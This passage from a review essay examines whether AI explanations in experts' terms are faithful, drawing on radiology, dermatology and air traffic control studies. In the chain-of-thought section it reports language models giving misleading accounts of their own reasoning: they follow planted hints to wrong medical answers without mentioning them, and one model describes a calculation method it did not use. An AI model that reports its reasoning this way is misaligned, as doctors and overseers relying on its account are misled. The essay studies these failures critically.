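Reporting both marks, as Pazzani and colleagues want, would give birdwatchers a second feature to check and a better chance of catching a mistake. But if the marks are a wing bar and an eye ring, the statement "the network chose this species because of its wing bar and eye ring" would be false of both networks. It could also lead a birdwatcher to think, wrongly, that a network trained on wing bars can still use the eye ring when a leaf hides the wing bar in a new photograph.

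There are two ways to make the explanation true. One is to claim less, as in "The network relied on the wing bar. An eye ring also distinguishes this species." The other is to change the system, for example by averaging the two networks' predictions, so that the answer depends on both marks. Designers of matched explanations for radiologists can likewise limit what the explanation claims about the model, or constrain the model until experts' terms describe it.

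### Models that must use experts' findings

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took the first route. A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the image. The first step, $g$, is a neural network that estimates concepts experts have chosen and labelled in the training images. The second step, $f$, predicts the answer from those estimates alone.

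In an invented example, a model checks a chest X-ray for edema using three findings. It multiplies its estimate for each finding by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 3.

| Finding | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze in both lungs | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The score is 4.3 − 3 = 1.3, which the logistic formula, $1/(1+e^{-1.3})$, converts to a 79% probability of edema. The radiologist notices that the heart only looks large because of how the X-ray was taken, and sets the estimate for an enlarged heart to 0. The score falls to −1.1 and the probability to 25%. The explanation "edema, because of the haze and the enlarged heart" was therefore an accurate account of the second step, and the radiologist could reject the part that was wrong.

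Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, using ten findings that radiologists use to grade arthritis. The model's typical error in the grade was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. When they replaced the model's estimates of two findings with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3. They took the correct values from the dataset's labels, so the test simulated a radiologist who makes no mistakes.

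Using experts' concepts can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant clues. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The concept models misidentified about 48% of the birds, while an ordinary network misidentified 63%.

A network that outputs concepts alongside its answer gives much weaker evidence that those concepts affected the answer. Pazzani and colleagues trained networks to output both the species and features such as wing pattern. Correcting the wing bar output in such a network would not change the predicted species, so even if that output is correct, it is no evidence that the wing bar mattered. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the knee findings from inside an ordinary network after training. The recovered values correlated less well with the true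 ones (0.72, against 0.84 for the concept models).

### Information that leaks through the concepts

The explanation is accurate only if each number measures what its label names. Suppose the word "portable" on an X-ray helps to predict edema but isn't on the list of findings. During training, the network could learn to score "enlarged heart" at 0.80 when the word is present and 0.70 when it is absent, and a flexible second step could learn to treat those values very differently. The radiologist would see "enlarged heart" either way. Researchers call this leakage.

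Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each component for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information, so in the worst case one component could encode the whole image. They propose penalising any information in a component that the concept's true value would not supply.

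Leakage also undermines corrections. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts can't express, so the model may hide signs of spread in its estimate of the grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with grade. Parisini and colleagues say that a concept leaks when its estimate $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the answer $Y$ than its true value $C_i$ does:

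$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The simplest remedy is to train the two steps separately and pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. In the example, 0.80 and 0.70 both become "yes", so the difference between them can no longer carry information about the word "portable". This can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, which had 112 concepts and 200 species, an ordinary network got 17.5% of the species wrong. A concept model got 19.9% wrong when its steps were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained separately. On the knee X-rays, separate training hardly reduced accuracy, probably because the standard arthritis grade is defined by findings of this kind.

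*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it can get the information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage as long as experts' corrections still improve the answer, and he proposes a training method that encourages this kind of leakage.

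That is a sensible standard for a model that experts can correct, but it is too weak for one presented as explaining its own answers. A radiologist who reads "haze and an enlarged heart" will assume that those findings account for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems too strong for a yes/no model, whose second step uses only the listed findings. A short list may make the model inaccurate, but its answer still follows from those findings.

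Developers need more than one test to find out whether a model depends on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a model whose leakage score looks ideal, at near zero, even though the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a check that would help expose such a model. Researchers correct some concepts and corrupt others, and a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both changes.

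Even a yes/no model doesn't explain how it detects each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga cites research showing that a network can detect a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to that concept. The model may report an enlarged heart partly because of something elsewhere in the image. A radiologist can at least look at the heart and check whether it is enlarged, which is a good reason to prefer concepts that people can verify by eye.

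### The smallest set of findings that guarantees the answer

An abductive explanation is the smallest set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's output. Any other patient with the same values for those features would get the same output, whatever their other features.

If the edema model takes only yes/no findings and reports edema when the score is above zero, a patient with haze and an enlarged heart but no fluid scores 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Haze and an enlarged heart together guarantee a report of edema with or without fluid, so the abductive explanation is "haze and an enlarged heart" and leaves fluid out. It needs both findings because the score could be 0 with only an enlarged heart and −1 with only haze. This explanation is exact, whereas LIME and SHAP give approximations, but it guarantees only the model's output, not that the patient has the disease.

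Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used such explanations to check whether models rely on critical symptoms, which are enough on their own for a clinician to diagnose a disease. For each patient with the critical symptoms, they checked whether the remaining features still guaranteed the model's diagnosis. If so, the model didn't need the symptoms, and Sonna and Grastien counted the case as misaligned.

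All three simple kinds of model tested diagnosed every critical case correctly. On the breast cancer data, however, even the best model was aligned in only about 14% of the 180 critical cases. On the heart disease data, the best model was aligned in more than 94% of the 37 critical cases.

These figures illustrate the method better than they describe clinical reasoning. Sonna and Grastien found their critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations that always went with a positive diagnosis, and no clinician chose them. The breast cancer results also appear to have reversed labels. The paper lists 357 positive cases, which is the number of benign tumours in that dataset, so its "critical symptoms" are probably signs that a tumour is harmless.

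The test is also very strict, because a model with two good reasons for a diagnosis fails it. Sonna and Grastien suggest a looser version in which one of the model's abductive explanations has to contain the critical symptoms. This would let a designer pick the explanation that clinicians find most familiar without saying anything false, but it could still hide a great deal. In their data on mental health treatment among technology workers, being a US citizen was the feature that most often mattered to two of the models. If one abductive explanation contained symptoms and another contained citizenship, showing only the first would be accurate but misleading.

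Abductive explanations also need named inputs. For a network that reads X-rays directly, the smallest sufficient set would consist of pixels. Developers could avoid this by applying the method to the second step of a concept model, as in the edema example.

Experts could also write the rules themselves. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a user's decision rules into an equivalent neural network, which can suggest better thresholds or a better arrangement of the rules. In an early study, 14 participants from a university wrote rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred their own rules to the more accurate ones they had been given as a guide. An explanation built this way would be familiar to the user and faithful to the model, but the participants' choices suggest users may accept less accurate predictions to get it.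 Specialists might write better rules than these participants, though they may be just as attached to them.

### Reasons supplied by a second system

Developers of early expert systems faced a version of this problem. MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, explained its advice by listing the rules it had applied. These explanations were faithful, but William Clancey pointed out in 1983 that they often left out what a student would need to understand the advice. For example, one rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason because MYCIN could apply the rule without it.

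Wick and Thompson concluded in 1992 that explaining a decision was a separate problem from making it. In their method, reconstructive explanation, a second program takes the expert system's conclusion and builds an argument for it that suits the user. The second program can reorganise the original reasoning and draw on knowledge the expert system never used.

Meske and colleagues' Explanatory AI revives this idea with language models. Wick and Thompson's program could draw on the expert system's own line of reasoning. But a language model that explains an image classifier usually has only the image, the answer and perhaps a heat map, none of which shows how the classifier reached its answer.

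Whether the second system's explanation is truthful depends on its wording. A radiologist can check the sentence "This X-ray shows patchy opacity, which is consistent with pneumonia" because it is a claim about the patient. But the language model has no basis for a claim about the classifier, such as "The classifier reported pneumonia because of patchy opacity." Careful wording may not be enough, because if Yang and colleagues are right that people expect an AI to decide as they would, many readers will take the first sentence to mean the second.

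A second system may also be able to write an equally good rationale for a wrong answer. Developers could test for this by giving it the opposite diagnosis and asking for a rationale. If radiologists find both rationales equally convincing, neither helps them judge whether the classifier was right.

### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the same system produces the reasoning and then the answer, the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a rationale that a second system adds afterwards. The reasoning is also easy to get in expert terms, since a model that has learned from radiologists' reports can write like a radiologist.

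Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation.

1. Relevance: each step affects the answer. If someone can reverse a step and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
2. Dependence: the answer follows from the stated steps and not from some unstated cause.
3. Completeness: the steps include every important influence on the answer, though not every detail of the computation.
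4. Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of the field. They are less strict about this one, since a model could reason badly and report it accurately.

Researchers examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation matched how people do the sum but left out part of what the model had done.

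A common test of completeness is to include the answer in the question as a hint. Barez and colleagues cite research on two models from early 2025. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable failure rate is dangerous where the stakes are high. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 14 of the 35 on medical AI as relying on the written reasoning to make the system interpretable.

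*Medical questions*

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. After each model answered and gave its reasoning, the researchers blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because a diagnosis that rests on five findings should often survive the loss of one, whether a doctor or a model made it.

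The results with hints are harder to dismiss. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. A doctor reading their reasoning would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint. The order of the options, another known source of bias, made little difference.

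Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in questions they gave to models. For example, they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B still discussed acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

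Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. But a careful reader would at least mention the new detail, which the models did in only 10.5% of cases. Deleting or altering steps in the written reasoning also left accuracy almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, since decorative reasoning might still help a doctor check the answer. Most of the 11 models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

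*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the stated reasoning of models that read medical images can affect their answers. The researchers altered one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and then let the model finish its answer. The answer changed to match the altered reasoning in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence instead, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. The same model can therefore look much more or less faithful depending on how it is tested.

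These results are compatible because written reasoning can affect the answer and still omit what influenced the reasoning. For example, a hint might lead a model to write "there is a mass in the right lung", and that sentence might then lead it to answer "cancer". Changing the sentence would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass Bhowal and colleagues' test, but it would fail a test of completeness because it doesn't mention the hint. Radiologists need to know both whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether it omits an influence, which could be the word "portable".

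Accuracy is a poor substitute for testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that clinical language models' correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than their incorrect ones. This may be because a model that has effectively memorised an answer relies little on the steps it writes down.

### Testing whether heat maps mark what mattered

A matched explanation of an X-ray should also show where each finding is, usually with a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heat-map methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that reflects that learning should then change completely, but some methods' maps barely changed because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Grad-CAM, another heat-map method, passed the test, but passing rules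 out only gross failure. Pazzani and colleagues point out that such checks are too coarse to compare methods that differ slightly.

A later study compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps consistently did worse than the radiologists at locating disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM was the best of the seven but still differed significantly from the human benchmark. These results are a good reason not to use heat maps to locate disease. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a map that correctly showed that a network relied on a chest drain would also score badly.

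To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into a grid of up to 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how much each model's answer changed. They then compared the patches that mattered with those the heat map highlighted. For three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, the correlation was slightly negative, so the maps tended to highlight patches that mattered less. On a second dataset, the correlation for MedGemma was close to zero.

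LLaVA-RAD had a small positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its heat maps can't explain much because it barely uses the image. Some heat maps also made models look worse than they were. The MedGemma versions relied more on the area radiologists marked than their heat maps suggested.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these vision-language models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps located disease significantly better than chance. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because one classifier's maps placed 20.9% of their weight inside the radiologists' outlines, slightly less than the best result for a vision-language model, 21.4%. The classifiers were also left out of the patch-by-patch comparison, the most direct test of faithfulness.

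The same idea can produce explanations as well as test them. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces MedFocus, which alters anatomical regions that clinicians recognise and measures the effect on the answer. It identified the evidence behind models' answers more faithfully than existing methods. An explanation such as "hiding the left lung base changed the answer" uses a radiologist's terms and describes a measured effect. But it doesn't identify what the model detected there, so the radiologist still has to supply the finding.

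Few developers test their explanations thoroughly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, covers 14 studies of explanations for breast imaging. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none of the 14 tested how the explanations affected the people reading the images.

### What each design can truthfully claim

The edema example shows how the choice of design limits what a display can say.

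| Design | A statement the design can support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept model with yes/no findings | "The model reported edema because it detected haze and an enlarged heart." | Experts must label training images, and accuracy suffers if the list omits something important |
| Concept model that may use other information | "Haze and an enlarged heart raised the probability. Unnamed features may have too." | The radiologist can't check the unnamed part |
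| Abductive explanation | "This model reports edema for every patient with haze and an enlarged heart." | It needs named inputs, and there may be other sufficient sets |
| Test on named regions | "Hiding the heart changed the answer." | It takes many extra runs and doesn't name the finding |
| Rationale from a second system | "Haze and an enlarged heart are consistent with edema." | It is no evidence of how the model decided |
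| The model's own written reasoning | "The model wrote these reasons before answering." | Its influence and completeness need testing for each model and task |

The yes/no concept model is the strongest candidate for explanations that are both faithful and in expert terms, especially if an abductive explanation then picks out the findings that determined the answer. Its labelling is expensive, but it may need fewer training images. On the knee X-rays, one of Koh and colleagues' concept models needed only about a quarter of the training data to match an ordinary network.

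A harder problem arises when a model is accurate because it uses something experts have no word for. This may be true of the fine detail that Makino and colleagues' networks used to assess microcalcifications. A yes/no concept model would lose that information. A model that kept it could still give radiologists an honest explanation in their own terms, but only if they were also told that part of the evidence had no name.

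## Air traffic control: advice that matches the controller's own strategy

Air traffic controllers have taken part in the most direct experiments on matching in a safety-critical job. Most matched the machine's advice, rather than its explanation, to the individual controller's strategy. The machine recommended what that controller would probably have done anyway, and researchers recorded whether the controller accepted it.

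### One conflict, several good solutions

En-route controllers handle aircraft cruising between airports. They must keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, the controller has a conflict to resolve.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B is flying east at the same altitude, and they will reach the same point in a few minutes. The controller could turn A left to pass behind B, or turn B right to pass behind A. Smaller turns for both aircraft might also work, or a change of speed or altitude. All of these can be safe, and controllers disagree about which is best.

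Several earlier attempts to automate air traffic control work failed because controllers wouldn't accept the system's solutions. One proposed remedy is to increase strategic conformance, the degree to which an automated system's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, distinguishes matching the operator's solution from matching the reasoning behind it. Two controllers might both turn aircraft A left, one to save fuel and the other to keep aircraft B's path clear for a later descent. A system that turned aircraft A left would match both controllers' solutions but perhaps neither one's reasoning. Westin expects matching solutions to be most useful where no objective standard identifies the best solution.

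### MUFASA: controllers' own solutions as machine advice

Researchers on MUFASA, a European project that Westin worked on, recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as the machine's advice, so they could guarantee a match without building an AI.

1. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland worked through two-minute traffic scenarios without help. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. The same conflict came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points so that nobody would notice.
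2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. The controllers then handled the same traffic with an "automated" adviser. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
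|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings, although they reported afterwards that they had not recognised them as their own. Both sets of advice were workable and came from human controllers, so this is good evidence that people more readily accept advice that resembles their own practice.

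Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully, in which case a higher acceptance rate can be a sign of less checking.

The simulation was also much simpler than real air traffic control, with no wind and every aircraft at the same altitude, and it ran at four times normal speed. The controllers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and three were still trainees.

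### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. The MUFASA researchers suspected that controllers were inconsistent, distrusted machines, or couldn't see from the display why the advice made sense. A 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested these ideas on 14 Swedish controllers.

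Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three. Each of the 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times, and only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. But 11 followed a broader rule in at least three of their four attempts. Seven usually sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, and four usually sent it in front. A controller with such a rule might turn one aircraft one day and the other the next, so a replay of one turn could seem wrong to the controller who made it. This also makes a matched system harder to design, because developers have to decide which features of a controller's solutions make up their strategy.

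Evidence on distrust of machines is limited. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to automation, and accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions. Afterwards they rated the advice attributed to a colleague as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same. Two respondents said they accepted advice they disagreed with, which is another reason to be careful with acceptance rates.

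Nine trainees tested the display. They found a more detailed diagram easier to understand, but it made no difference to how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions that matched their own strategy (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7%), a difference that could easily be chance.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

Researchers on MAHALO, a later European project, asked whether AI for controllers should match their strategies or explain itself, and tested both at once. Thirty-four controllers took part, and *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) analyses the results from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. They averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden, much more than the controllers in MUFASA.

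Each controller first solved six conflicts six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own usual solution. The researchers had planned to train a separate machine-learning model for each person but had too little data. They instead looked for patterns in the controller's six attempts at each conflict.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian version and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
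- Optimised advice came from a system that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. It used no data from controllers.

They tested each of these at three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, a line showed the recommended heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, a ring around the aircraft with red zones marking the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a sentence describing the solution and the separation it aimed for.

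Four to six weeks after the first session, every controller worked through all nine combinations in two of the original conflicts. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees in scenario B. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude, but only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright.

| | Agreement with the advice | Other differences |
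|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised rated above personal and group | Controllers altered the planned separation least with optimised advice (0.5 miles on average, against 1.6 for personal and 1.5 for group) |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference | With more information, agreement rose for group advice and fell for personal and optimised |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised rated above group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice |
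| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group rated above optimised | Controllers altered the planned separation most with optimised advice |

Personal advice did better in Sweden than in Italy, but controllers did not agree with it significantly more than with both alternatives in any of the four cases. Transparency had no main effect on any measure. If anything, more information tended to make controllers' responses less favourable.

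In scenario A, the personal advice may not have matched the Italian controllers' own strategies, so their result may not be evidence against matching. They rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done than the advice based on their own records. Six attempts at a conflict are very few for identifying a habit, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the pair.

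The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning system different options. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The contrast between the countries may therefore have little to do with differences between Italian and Swedish controllers.

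### Preferred separation and the effect of more information

Controllers are legally required to keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart, but they add a margin that varies from person to person. In each scenario, Westin and colleagues split the controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the separation the optimised advice aimed for.

The half with closer preferences generally responded better to the optimised advice. In Italy's scenario B, at the highest level of transparency, their median change to the planned separation was 0 miles, compared with 2.6 miles for the other half. In Sweden's scenario B the figures were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

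This suggests why more information could lower acceptance. Suppose a controller usually keeps aircraft 10 miles apart, and the system recommends a small turn, shown only as a line on the screen. The turn looks reasonable, so the controller accepts it. If the display also shows that the turn will leave 6.6 miles between the aircraft, the controller can see that this is less than their usual margin and may increase the turn. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim to help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, even if they accept fewer solutions as a result.

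The comparison is exploratory because the researchers divided the controllers after seeing how their separation distances clustered, and each half contained only seven or nine people. Seven measures, four scenarios and three displays gave 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were significant, while chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favoured the half with closer preferences, so the general pattern is more credible than any single result.

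### Acceptance is not safety

These experiments only indirectly test Kaufman and Kirsh's principle that explanations should follow the way experts reason. MUFASA and MAHALO varied whether the machine reached the answer the expert preferred. MAHALO also varied the explanation, using terms that controllers work with, such as headings and separation. But every controller saw the same three displays, and none followed the order in which a controller works through a conflict.

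Matching the controller's preferred solution is reasonable in air traffic control because a conflict usually has several safe solutions. It would be dangerous in radiology, where a patient either has edema or doesn't. If an AI reported whatever the radiologist was already inclined to conclude, the radiologist would readily accept its advice, but it wouldn't catch the radiologist's mistakes. The higher acceptance rate in MUFASA therefore may not carry over to diagnosis.

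The two projects recorded acceptance, agreement, workload and response time, but neither measured safety as a main outcome. In MUFASA, the researchers told controllers that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, so the controllers had no unsafe advice to catch and the study could not measure whether they relied on the advice appropriately.

A system that imitates a controller might make unsafe advice harder to catch. Controllers responded about a second faster to their own solutions. That could be because familiar advice is easier to check, or because people check it less carefully. Westin warns that matching can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable the system is, and considers this an ethical problem for designers. It would help to run an experiment that mixed in a few unsafe suggestions, some in the controller's usual style and some not.

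### When the system should disagree

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023), Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues set out 20 guidelines based on the MAHALO project. They recommend that a system look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible. If the system goes against those preferences, it should be able to explain why its solution is better. They expect explanations to help most when the controller and system disagree, or when the controller doesn't understand what the system is doing.

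This differs from giving every expert a matched explanation. A controller who sees the solution they would have chosen already knows a good reason for it. But if the system aims for 7 miles of separation and the controller prefers 10, the explanation could be that the smaller turn saves fuel and still leaves 2 miles to spare. MAHALO did not test an explanation like that. Its most detailed display showed the system's target separation but gave no reason to prefer it to the controller's usual margin.

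The results do not fully support some of the guidelines. Cocchioni and colleagues report the greatest benefit from personal advice with little transparency, which they label "Confusing AI" because it does the right thing without the user knowing why. However, controllers in Italy preferred the optimised advice in scenario A. Another guideline is that advice based on the group's preferences brings no added benefit, but Swedish controllers in scenario B agreed with such advice more than with the optimised advice.

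Their suggestion to personalise the separation distance has better support. A controller could set a preferred distance within safe limits, and the system could optimise everything else. This would also need far less data than learning a person's whole strategy.

### Later studies of matched advice

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that personalised advice tends to increase acceptance. It also indicates how much data a personal model needs. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to train models of just two controllers. Those models could predict only heading changes, although some studies have found that controllers prefer to change altitude.

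Of the same two controllers, the more consistent one accepted a solution from the other only if it looked identical to their own. The one with less radar experience sometimes adopted the other's solution because it seemed more efficient. Matching a controller's own strategy may therefore matter more for experienced controllers, although two people are far too few to establish that.

Guleria and colleagues have also tested a compromise. Their system generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the most efficient one, scores each for similarity and efficiency, and recommends the one with the best weighted total. Controllers liked advice in their own style best, the compromise almost as much, and the most efficient solution least. If that holds in larger trials, a system could gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance.

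Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested a different way to combine the two in their 2015 follow-up. A new system would begin by closely matching the controller and gradually move towards more efficient solutions as trust grew. None of the studies described here tested this. One risk is that controllers would learn to trust the system while it mostly agreed with them, and so would know little about how good its advice is when it disagrees.

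JARVIS, a European project running until 2026, includes a digital assistant that uses historical data to mimic human reasoning, according to *JARVIS* (2025) from ENAC, the French civil aviation university. In March 2025, eight controllers with more than 10 years' experience tried the assistant at ENAC. They worked with advice learned from real controllers' decisions, with advice based on expert judgement, and with conflict detection alone. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reported that it was too early to give results. The comparison with conflict detection alone is valuable because MUFASA and MAHALO compared different kinds of advice with one another.

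### Explanations built around the controller's task

Other recent work leaves the choice of solution to the controller. In 2024, the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a display based on the same idea as the solution space diagram. It shows which headings and speeds are safe. Like Miller's evaluative AI, it supplies evidence about the options without recommending one, so controllers can use it whatever their personal style.

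*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for routes within this kind of space, so the reasons for its choices should be easy to draw on a display that controllers can already read. This is equivalent to building experts' concepts into a model instead of adding an explanation afterwards. The algorithm finds a route in under 4 milliseconds on average, fast enough for controllers to try out alternatives, but Zou and colleagues have not tested whether controllers understand its choices.

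The closest test of matched explanations comes from Project Bluebird in the UK. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two automated agents direct simulated traffic. Each agent displayed the other aircraft it treated as relevant to its decision, a feature the researchers chose after discussions with controllers. One agent, Falcon, also displayed its complete plan for each flight.

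These displays let controllers find faults in the agents' reasoning. The simpler agent, Hawk, treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", so Hawk was too cautious. They also noticed that Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. Falcon's plans were useful but gave the controllers a lot to interpret.

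The controllers could follow the agents' decisions, but that did not make them trust the agents. Their trust depended on how well the agents controlled traffic, and they became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching rather than working. Still, the findings support Kaufman and Kirsh's claim that experts can cross-examine a system whose reasons are in their own terms, and they show controllers doing so when the system was at fault.

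Controllers at work may have little time for this. In MUFASA, they took five or six seconds to respond to advice. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with eight expert instructors about an assistant for routine tasks that don't affect separation. The instructors wanted to know what the assistant was doing, but preferred brief alerts with further detail on request. One said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." They also considered five seconds too short to veto an action and asked for 10 or 15.

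Some explanations aren't needed until after the traffic has cleared. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that classifies each conflict and picks a strategy from a ranked list. It records these choices, which instructors and controllers can replay after a training scenario to check whether they agree with its strategy.

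## Medicine: do explanations in clinicians' terms improve diagnosis?

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and an early melanoma is hard to tell from an ordinary mole, or nevus. Dermatologists examine suspicious spots under magnification and look for named features, such as thick branched lines or grey patterns. An AI explanation that matches how they reason can therefore use an existing vocabulary, although dermatologists use more than one version of it.

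In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built an AI that explains its diagnoses with these features and tested it on 116 clinicians. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident and more likely to agree with the AI, but not significantly more accurate. However, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points in a second study, in 2025.

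### How the system names and locates features

Chanda and colleagues first listed typical features with dermatologists' help. Signs of melanoma include white lines and black dots near the edge of the skin spot, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then reviewed 3,611 images of spots that a biopsy had identified. They knew each diagnosis, chose the features that supported it and outlined where they appeared.

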